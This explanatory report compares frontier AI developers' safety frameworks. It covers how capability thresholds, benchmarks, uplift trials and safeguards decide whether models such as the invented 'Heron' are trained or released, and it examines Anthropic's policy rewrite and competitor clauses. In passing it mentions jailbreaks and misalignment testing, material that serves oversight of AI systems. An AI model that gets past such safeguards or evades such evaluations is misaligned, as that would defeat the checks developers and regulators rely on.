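# AI safety frameworks compared: capability thresholds, benchmarks and compliance standards

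## What are capability thresholds, safety benchmarks and compliance standards?

Developers and regulators use capability thresholds, safety benchmarks and compliance standards to judge whether an advanced AI model is safe enough to train further, release or keep in service. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, at which the developer is supposed to add stronger protections or stop. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models by their scores. A compliance standard is a set of requirements, in a technical standard, a code or a law, that mostly concern whether the company wrote a plan, ran its tests and reported what it found.

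Capability thresholds appear mostly in documents that developers write themselves, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) treats these as one kind of policy under different names. The general term is safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, names three risk areas where consensus is emerging: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. The severe harms in question are mass casualties or economic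 damage in the tens of billions of dollars.

### One model from training to release

A company about to train a large model can't test it yet, but it knows roughly how much computation the training will take. Some laws use that figure to decide which models they cover. If the model is over the legal threshold, the company has legal duties, which may include publishing a safety framework. Exceeding the threshold doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. A company without a framework could start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a partly filled-in document for a hypothetical developer. METR, a research non-profit that studies how to test advanced models, based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

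Testing starts during training and continues before and after release. It can begin with a benchmark, which takes few resources to run. Heron answers a few hundred questions about laboratory virology, and software marks the answers. The company's staff choose both the questions and the harness, meaning the software, tools and budget they use to run the model.

If Heron outscores human experts, the result has no consequence until somebody has written down which score counts. A few developers lean towards setting such scores. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024; December 2025 edition) singles out xAI and Magic for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Other developers usually treat a score as one piece of evidence among several. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it used a public benchmark called LAB-Bench, but it also ran trials of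 how much the model helped novices and tested whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

So Heron's developer also runs a slower test. It recruits people with no laboratory training, gives half of them Heron and the other half an ordinary search engine, and compares how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. The difference is called uplift, which means how much more someone can do with a model than without it. The company then compares the uplift with the capability threshold in its framework to decide whether Heron has crossed it.

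The company has a conflict of interest because it is judging a product it wants to sell. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists this among the difficulties of the whole approach, since companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. It also recommends thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce.

If Heron has crossed the threshold, the company may still be able to release it. The Frontier Model Forum describes two thresholds that work in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability" threshold, identifies a model that could do extreme harm without further protection. The second is a judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable once safeguards are in place. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, limiting who gets access, and protecting its weights (the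 learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. The company releases Heron if the safeguards are good enough. Otherwise it holds the model back and, in the worst case, stops developing it.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help someone create a biological weapon (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The developers described the safeguards as a precaution.

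Compliance standards apply to the company throughout, and they become visible to outsiders around release. An auditor or regulator checks whether the company published its framework, followed it and documented the results. Passing this check doesn't establish that the model is safe. Heron could be dangerous even though its developer complied fully, because the developer set its threshold too high. The developer could also be in breach over a harmless model if it never published anything.

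### Four kinds of threshold

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes thresholds in general as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary", but this doesn't specify what is being measured. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four possibilities.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), above which a law applies to a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Computation is easy to count, and so far models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better algorithms let developers build risky models with less computation, and many large models have no seriously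 harmful abilities. The Forum would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which was current in December 2025, a model reaches the "CBRN-3" threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Capability is more closely related to the hazard than the amount of computation used to train the model, and it is easier to establish than the probability of a disaster. It is still a proxy for risk, because the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a dozen vetted laboratories use.

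Outcome-based thresholds are defined by the harm a model could help cause in a described scenario. In one scenario from Meta's framework, small groups of low or moderate skill gain enough scientific and operational ability to carry out complex chemical and biological work, and known weapons spread as a result. The threshold depends on whether the model would uniquely enable that scenario. Meta counts doctorate-level knowledge of biology as an enabling capability, but a model with that knowledge could still fall short of the outcome if the plot also needs hands-on skill that the model can't supply.

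A risk threshold is a limit on risk itself, stated as a combination of likelihood and severity. An invented example is a rule that the chance of Heron's release contributing to an event with more than 1,000 deaths must stay below one in a million per year. (The UK's National Risk Register uses more than 1,000 deaths as one mark of a catastrophic event.) Aviation regulators set limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have decades of data and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has the equivalent for AI-assisted pandemics, so a figure like one in a million would be mostly expert guesswork. This is the main reason why capability thresholds became the most common kind in safety frameworks, since people can measure capabilities even though risk is what matters.

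The labels have shifted somewhat. In February 2025 the Forum presented outcome-based thresholds as a separate type, a possible bridge between capability and risk. By June it listed "outcome-focused thresholds" as another name for the judgement a developer makes after adding safeguards. Both texts use Meta's framework as an example.

Capability and outcome-based thresholds usually also need a baseline for measuring how much help a model adds. OpenAI's framework (version 2) uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a model gives novices in biology and chemistry with the tools available in 2021. The alternative is to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to whatever already exists, which may include competitors' released models. According to the Forum, a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead, and a moving baseline permits "risk creep". If five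 companies in turn each release a model slightly more useful to a weapon-maker than the last, no single release crosses the threshold, but the total danger grows.

### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company originally committed to pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the general idea. An RSP would specify which capabilities a developer could handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing would become too dangerous. METR wanted an RSP to cover five things: limits, protections, evaluation procedures, a planned response that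 included readiness to pause, and accountability to outsiders.

The approach was meant to win agreement from people who disagreed about AI risk. Those who feared catastrophe would get a halt when dangerous abilities appeared, and those who thought the fear premature could keep building until then. This depends on tests that work, and METR admitted that the science of such tests was very new. It also worried that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead, so it proposed an exception. A developer that had exhausted its other options, including lobbying hard for regulation, might in some circumstances continue, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

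METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. After readers worried that it was offering responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a replacement for regulation, it edited the text in October 2023 to make clear that it was not.

OpenAI followed with its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its own framework in 2024. Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the terms set out in the UK Government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework, explain when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", and describe how it would keep risks below that threshold.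 If its mitigations could not keep them there, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies would define the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", before the Paris summit of February 2025.

By METR's count, four more organisations signed later, and the UK Government added their names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises, which according to Pistillo included defining "realistic safety risk baselines".

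According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025, only ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework for severe risks. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had not. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The companies had promised to meet a deadline, but no law required them to.

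That began to change in 2025. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to defining measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, goes further. It obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues also pointed to South Korea's Basic Act on AI and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, but judged in November 2025 that most such measures were too new for anyone to tell whether they would work.

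METR hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would be practice for later rules, which is roughly what happened. It also guessed that outsiders would demand higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves. Neither the EU's Code nor the Californian law directly does this for capability thresholds. Both let developers set their own thresholds, although the Californian law then requires developers to follow the frameworks they wrote.

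### Five levels of agreement

People can disagree about whether two frameworks match because they are comparing different features. It helps to separate five levels of comparison.

1. Vocabulary: the words for the same idea. Google DeepMind writes of "Critical Capability Levels", Anthropic of "Capability Thresholds", and the drafters of the EU's Code of "systemic risk tiers".
2. Process: the steps a developer promises to take, such as testing during training, securing the weights and reviewing the policy. METR's count of nine common elements is mostly a comparison of this sort.
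3. The level that triggers action: how dangerous a model must be before anything happens. One company might act when a model helps a student copy a known weapon, another only when it helps an expert design a new one.
4. Measurement: how anyone finds out whether a model has reached that level. Two companies could adopt the same sentence word for word, and Heron could cross the threshold at the company that runs trials with novices and stay below it at the company that sets a multiple-choice exam.
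5. Consequence: what the developer must then do. In OpenAI's framework (version 2), a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at "Critical" needs them during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The published text of the frameworks shows whether they agree on vocabulary and process, but agreement on measurement is harder to see from outside. Pistillo reports the complaint that reasonable observers could differ over what OpenAI's 2023 framework meant by "meaningfully improved" assistance with weapons. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had proposed a stricter test for any threshold, which was that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met it. If a threshold fails this test, two companies can use identical wording for it and still make opposite decisions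 about the same model.

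## Do the developers' safety frameworks share a common structure?

Almost every developer with a safety framework describes the same basic sequence of steps. The developer chooses which risks to look for, sets thresholds for them, tests its models, applies safeguards, decides whether to go ahead, discloses what it found, and revises the framework as it learns. The frameworks differ most on what a company must do if a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards aren't good enough. They diverged further in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop in that situation.

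### The shared sequence

Most of the evidence for a common structure comes from a count by METR, which reviewed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and recorded which of nine elements each one contained.

Developers first choose which risks to cover. According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features: the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, the harm would be very large, there is a credible path to it, and it could be too fast or too permanent for anyone to correct. Developers look for such risks by threat modelling, which means working out who might cause a disaster, what steps they would take, and which steps a model could help with. Besides biological weapons and cyberattacks, the threat METR found most often is the automation of AI research, which could make the other dangers arrive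 sooner, though it isn't a disaster in itself.

Nine of the twelve frameworks then set capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. Nine companies also commit to testing at particular times. The right interval isn't obvious. Anthropic (2026) reports that it moved from testing every three months to every six to avoid rushed work. Only seven companies commit to elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability during testing. This gap is serious because testing without elicitation can underestimate a model. If a tester asks Heron, the invented model from the previous section, each question once and gives it no tools, Heron may fail at a task that a determined user could get it to do in an afternoon. The company will then wrongly conclude that Heron is below the threshold.

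All twelve companies describe measures against misuse after release, and all but Naver describe how they protect the model's weights. Nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Only six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) state both kinds of condition, and Cohere states neither. All twelve have provisions on accountability, such as oversight by a board or by outsiders, and plan to update their frameworks.

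Every company has measures against misuse, some kind of oversight and a plan for revision. A company could have all of these without ever having to delay a product. Elements that could force a delay are less common.

Counting also treats strong and weak commitments alike. METR credits both Meta and xAI with capability thresholds, although Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and no mitigation works, while xAI wrote of thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A count also doesn't show whether a threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model, or whether the company follows its own framework.

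### Two thresholds in sequence

The Forum's two thresholds cover the middle of the sequence. The first applies to a model without protections, and the second to the same model with its safeguards in place. The Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that this "if-then" arrangement gets the timing right. Under it, a developer doesn't spend money on heavy safeguards for harmless models, but knows in advance what would require it to build them.

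To make the second judgement, developers consider the test results, how well they expect the safeguards to work and how well society could cope with an attack. Meta also considers whether it plans to keep a model closed, give it to a limited group or publish the weights. The form of release matters because once anyone can download the weights, the company can't monitor users or withdraw the model.

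The second threshold is also much vaguer than the first. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its own "appropriately mitigate" it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critic ailabwatch considered version 2 of OpenAI's framework clearly better than version 1, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

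### Frameworks that fit less well

METR names four companies as unusual. Two of them, xAI and Magic, follow the sequence and differ mainly in their reliance on benchmark scores.

NVIDIA and Cohere depart further from the common structure because they start from a different set of risks. Cohere concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), Cohere explicitly rejects nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating models because it considers research on them methodologically immature. NVIDIA covers weapons and cyberattacks but adds large-scale unlawful discrimination, and it calculates risk from likelihood, severity and "observability". Neither company has capability thresholds in METR's count. This is unsurprising, because a capability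 threshold would be the wrong tool for a risk like discrimination against job applicants, which doesn't require an especially capable model.

A Chinese framework follows the same sequence. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Its stages are, in order, risk identification, threshold setting, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Crossing a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while crossing a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, calls for suspending development or deployment. This is recognisably the same design as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels.

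Chinese companies have done less. Besides Zhipu AI, Stelling and colleagues list 01.AI and Minimax among the companies that had promised a framework but not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. The common structure is therefore limited to companies that have published frameworks, which excludes the developers of some of the most widely used open-weight models.

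### How good are the frameworks?

METR recorded whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI tried to grade how fully each company had spelled it out. They wrote 65 criteria, derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The team scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, producing 780 scores. Definite commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked everything for consistency.

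The table shows their overall grades, from the March 2026 revision of the text, and how many of METR's nine elements each framework contains.

| Company | Elements present, of nine (METR) | Overall grade (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
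| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

METR's count is somewhat informative, since no company missing an element outscores one with all nine. But the six complete frameworks score only 18% to 34%.

The contrast is sharper for individual elements. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, yet seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. The top score for halting development when safeguards fall short was 50%, shared by four companies. One was xAI, which had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The scores also reflect the vagueness of the second threshold. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (tricks that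 get a model to answer what it should refuse).

Some of the low scores are hard to raise because the science is young, but not all of them. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where this company would score 75% and the median is 20%, even though companies in other industries have known for decades how to appoint risk officers and run audits.

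There are several reasons to treat these grades with caution. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of the frameworks, so a company's grade can be better or worse than its practices deserve. They acknowledge that they, too, check whether a commitment is present and not whether it is well designed, so a company can earn marks for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch anything. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Small differences in the grades mean little. The team put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also looks at other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic came first with version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

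### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless Anthropic had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic first made this pledge in the policy's original version, in 2023.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic has made four smaller revisions since. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It still contains capability thresholds, but for each one Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

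For some thresholds, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for the industry. If a model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will keep or improve its existing protections, and it expects to meet its industry recommendation. Its plans differ more from its recommendations for models that can automate AI research. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even users backed by leading states couldn't exploit or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep thorough logs of its internal development, test its models for misalignment and publish the results. It says it can't commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

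Anthropic still binds itself to delay in two cases, both limited to models it calls "highly capable". Such a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research. In the first case, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

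Neither case applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay then, although that is roughly when people worry most about a race. Heron is also outside both cases, because a model can help a novice make a pathogen without being able to replace a company's researchers. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies.

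In exchange, Anthropic has taken on more duties to explain itself. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report, which sets out the risks of its models and whether it believes the benefits justify them. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive, and Anthropic must describe what it did to press for regulation. It also keeps a public Roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the outsiders in its reward programme by January 2027. Anthropic grades these goals itself, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished this one in October 2026.

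Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, much like the one METR worried about in 2023. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. A more practical reason is that it can't specify years ahead which tests and controls a future model will need. Its earlier lists of required controls had proved too rigid.

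### Clauses about competitors

The old pledge was less absolute than Anthropic now suggests. The Frontier Model Forum collected the relevant clauses from six developers as they stood in June 2025, and Anthropic's already included an exception. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic stayed more careful than that developer and argued for regulation. The default changed in 2026. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop unless it could invoke the exception, whereas version 3.4 allows it to go ahead and explain itself in a Risk Report unless one of the two special cases applies.

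OpenAI has an exception much like Anthropic's old one, which lets it relax its requirements if another company has released a comparably capable system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Google's version was broader. In the second edition of its framework, Google warned that whether it adopted the whole set of protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

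Microsoft, Meta and Amazon account for competitors earlier, when they assess whether a model crosses a threshold. They judge marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond a baseline. Microsoft's baseline includes open-weight models, and Meta's includes other companies' most advanced models. This can have a larger effect than OpenAI's exception. If a rival has already released a model as capable as Heron, Heron may add no new risk and never cross the threshold. The company then doesn't have to relax a safeguard or announce anything, because the requirement never applied.

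Stelling and colleagues object that clauses like these tie safety standards to what the industry does rather than to how dangerous the models are, so that standards could fall everywhere at once. If a careless company releases a model as capable as Heron with weak protections, Heron's developer may lower its own protections as long as they stay somewhat stricter, and so may everyone else. The careless company would then set the minimum for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

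The developers can correctly answer that holding Heron back wouldn't take the careless company's model off the market. But that settles the matter only if one company's restraint doesn't affect the others, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the effect is large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices at one company spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He opposes a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

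This argument is in tension with the rewrite. If a good example is so powerful, a company that kept a firm promise to stop would have set a very good one. Amodei would probably answer that an example works best when it comes from a leading company, and that a company that stops loses its lead. But he also concedes that it works to some extent for companies that aren't leading, and the blogger thezvi focuses on this concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even the "top" practices are still far from adequate. If they are that inadequate, copying them doesn't compensate for the extra speed.

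### Stopping without a rule

Anthropic has still paused under its weaker promise. Version 3.1 of its policy made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Amodei described the training delay as proactive and not a response to a particular safety risk. He also called the delays costly, though investors seemed unworried. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) says the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence about the cost of stopping, and a six-week delay is much cheaper than an open-ended one.

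OpenAI's practice has also moved ahead of its published framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) reported that a new version was on the way, but the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still appears to be the latest one OpenAI has published. The company has announced stricter rules in blog posts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company reports that it is holding back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needs more time to meet its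 safety standards.

The difference between a rule and a choice matters most to people outside the companies. Under version 2.2, they could have predicted that Anthropic would stop if its safeguards fell short, and complained if it didn't. They could not have predicted the pause of November 2026 from version 3.4, which also gives them no basis for demanding another. Anthropic may fill part of this gap. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it plans a separate policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough.

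## Where do the developers' thresholds differ?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most similar thresholds for models that could help someone with modest training make a known biological or chemical weapon. Their thresholds differ more for novel weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They differ most on cyberattacks, for which OpenAI has two thresholds, Google DeepMind has one and Anthropic has none. This difference mattered in April 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had a new model that could complete the same long simulated attack on a company's network.

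*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three companies' wording in July 2026, but two of the three texts it used are no longer current. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps the cyber threshold word for word but adds lower levels in other areas. Anthropic's framework is now at version 3.4 and still has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) still appears to be current, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to it in September 2026, after the news of a rewrite.

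The table paraphrases the current thresholds.

| Area | Developer | Levels | What a model must do to reach them | Type | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Anthropic | 0 | No threshold | None | None |
| Cyberattack | OpenAI | 2 | High: automate whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or run new kinds of attack from a general goal | Capability | None stated |
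| Cyberattack | Google DeepMind | 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Outcome | A world without generative AI |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | 2 | Lower: significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. Upper: replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team making novel ones | Capability | Lower: none stated. Upper: the best models of 2023 |
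| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI | 2 | High: help novices create known threats. Critical: enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole process unaided | Capability | High: tools available in 2021. Critical: none stated |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Google DeepMind | 2 | Tracked: help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: help them enough to add severe expected harm | Outcome | A world without generative AI |
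| AI research | Anthropic | 1 | Replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress | Capability, or observed progress | Progress without significant help from AI |
| AI research | OpenAI | 2 | High: help as much as a mid-career engineer assigned to every researcher. Critical: fully automate AI research | Capability, or observed progress | OpenAI's research in 2024 |
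| AI research | Google DeepMind | 2 | Acceleration: have already sped up AI progress substantially. Automation: do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Observed progress, then capability | Historical rates of progress |

### Cyberattack

OpenAI defines both of its cyber levels by what a model can do. A model is at "High" if it can automate a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use in practice. To reach "Critical", it must be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says more generally that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up new ones.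 In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's one cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. To apply this threshold, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company's staff studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step costs attackers, and considered how much foreseeable advances in AI could reduce those costs.

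Suppose Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, can find and exploit flaws in ordinary office software without help. OpenAI would probably rate it High. Google DeepMind would also need to know whether attackers could do more damage with it. If criminals already knew of more flaws than they could exploit, and struggled mainly to collect ransoms, Heron might add little harm and stay below Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic would have no threshold for this capability.

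Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm and so would be fairly easy to harmonise. But they also point out that a model can reach High without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. The second point seems more important for anyone comparing decisions, because OpenAI defines High without mentioning an amount of harm. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at either of the other companies.

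Google DeepMind also sets less visible "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn it when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company must work out how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. If it decides that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still far off, the response may be to move the alert threshold. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policy documents, records that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

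Anthropic has never had a working cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a capability that could pose serious risks, but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026 without specifying either. That same month, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) stated that every member company had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, but its policy no longer fits that description.

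According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still tests for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but its policy does not commit it to triggering safeguards if the result is bad. Anthropic says it deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so it may have relevant rules there.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI define their lower weapons thresholds in nearly the same words. Anthropic's covers a model that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's High level covers a model that gives meaningful help to novices, whom it describes as having a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's threshold is also limited to known kinds of weapon,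 which it labels "non-novel".

Google DeepMind's critical level has a similar intent but different wording. It describes attackers by their resources instead of their education, and depends on whether they could cause severe additional harm in certain "reference scenarios". A biology graduate with a small budget fits all three companies' descriptions, but a wealthy group with no scientists might fit only Google DeepMind's.

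Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds differ in smaller ways. If Heron helped a novice to create a known threat but gave no help with deploying it, it would meet OpenAI's threshold as worded but arguably not Anthropic's, which covers both creation and deployment. Anthropic also requires that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its critical level, OpenAI lists them as an area for further research, and Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

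OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline and Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI are practically the same, because the generative models of 2021 could do very little to help someone trying to make a weapon. Google DeepMind takes rivals into account later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can count in a model's favour that another company already offers a similar model with weaker protections.

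The upper levels differ much more. Anthropic's upper level applies when a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few people, perhaps hundreds, whose expertise is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Such a team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top programmes. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least comparable to COVID-19. The baseline is the same team with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

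OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. It also covers a model that can use tools and equipment to complete the whole process by itself, even if the threat isn't novel.

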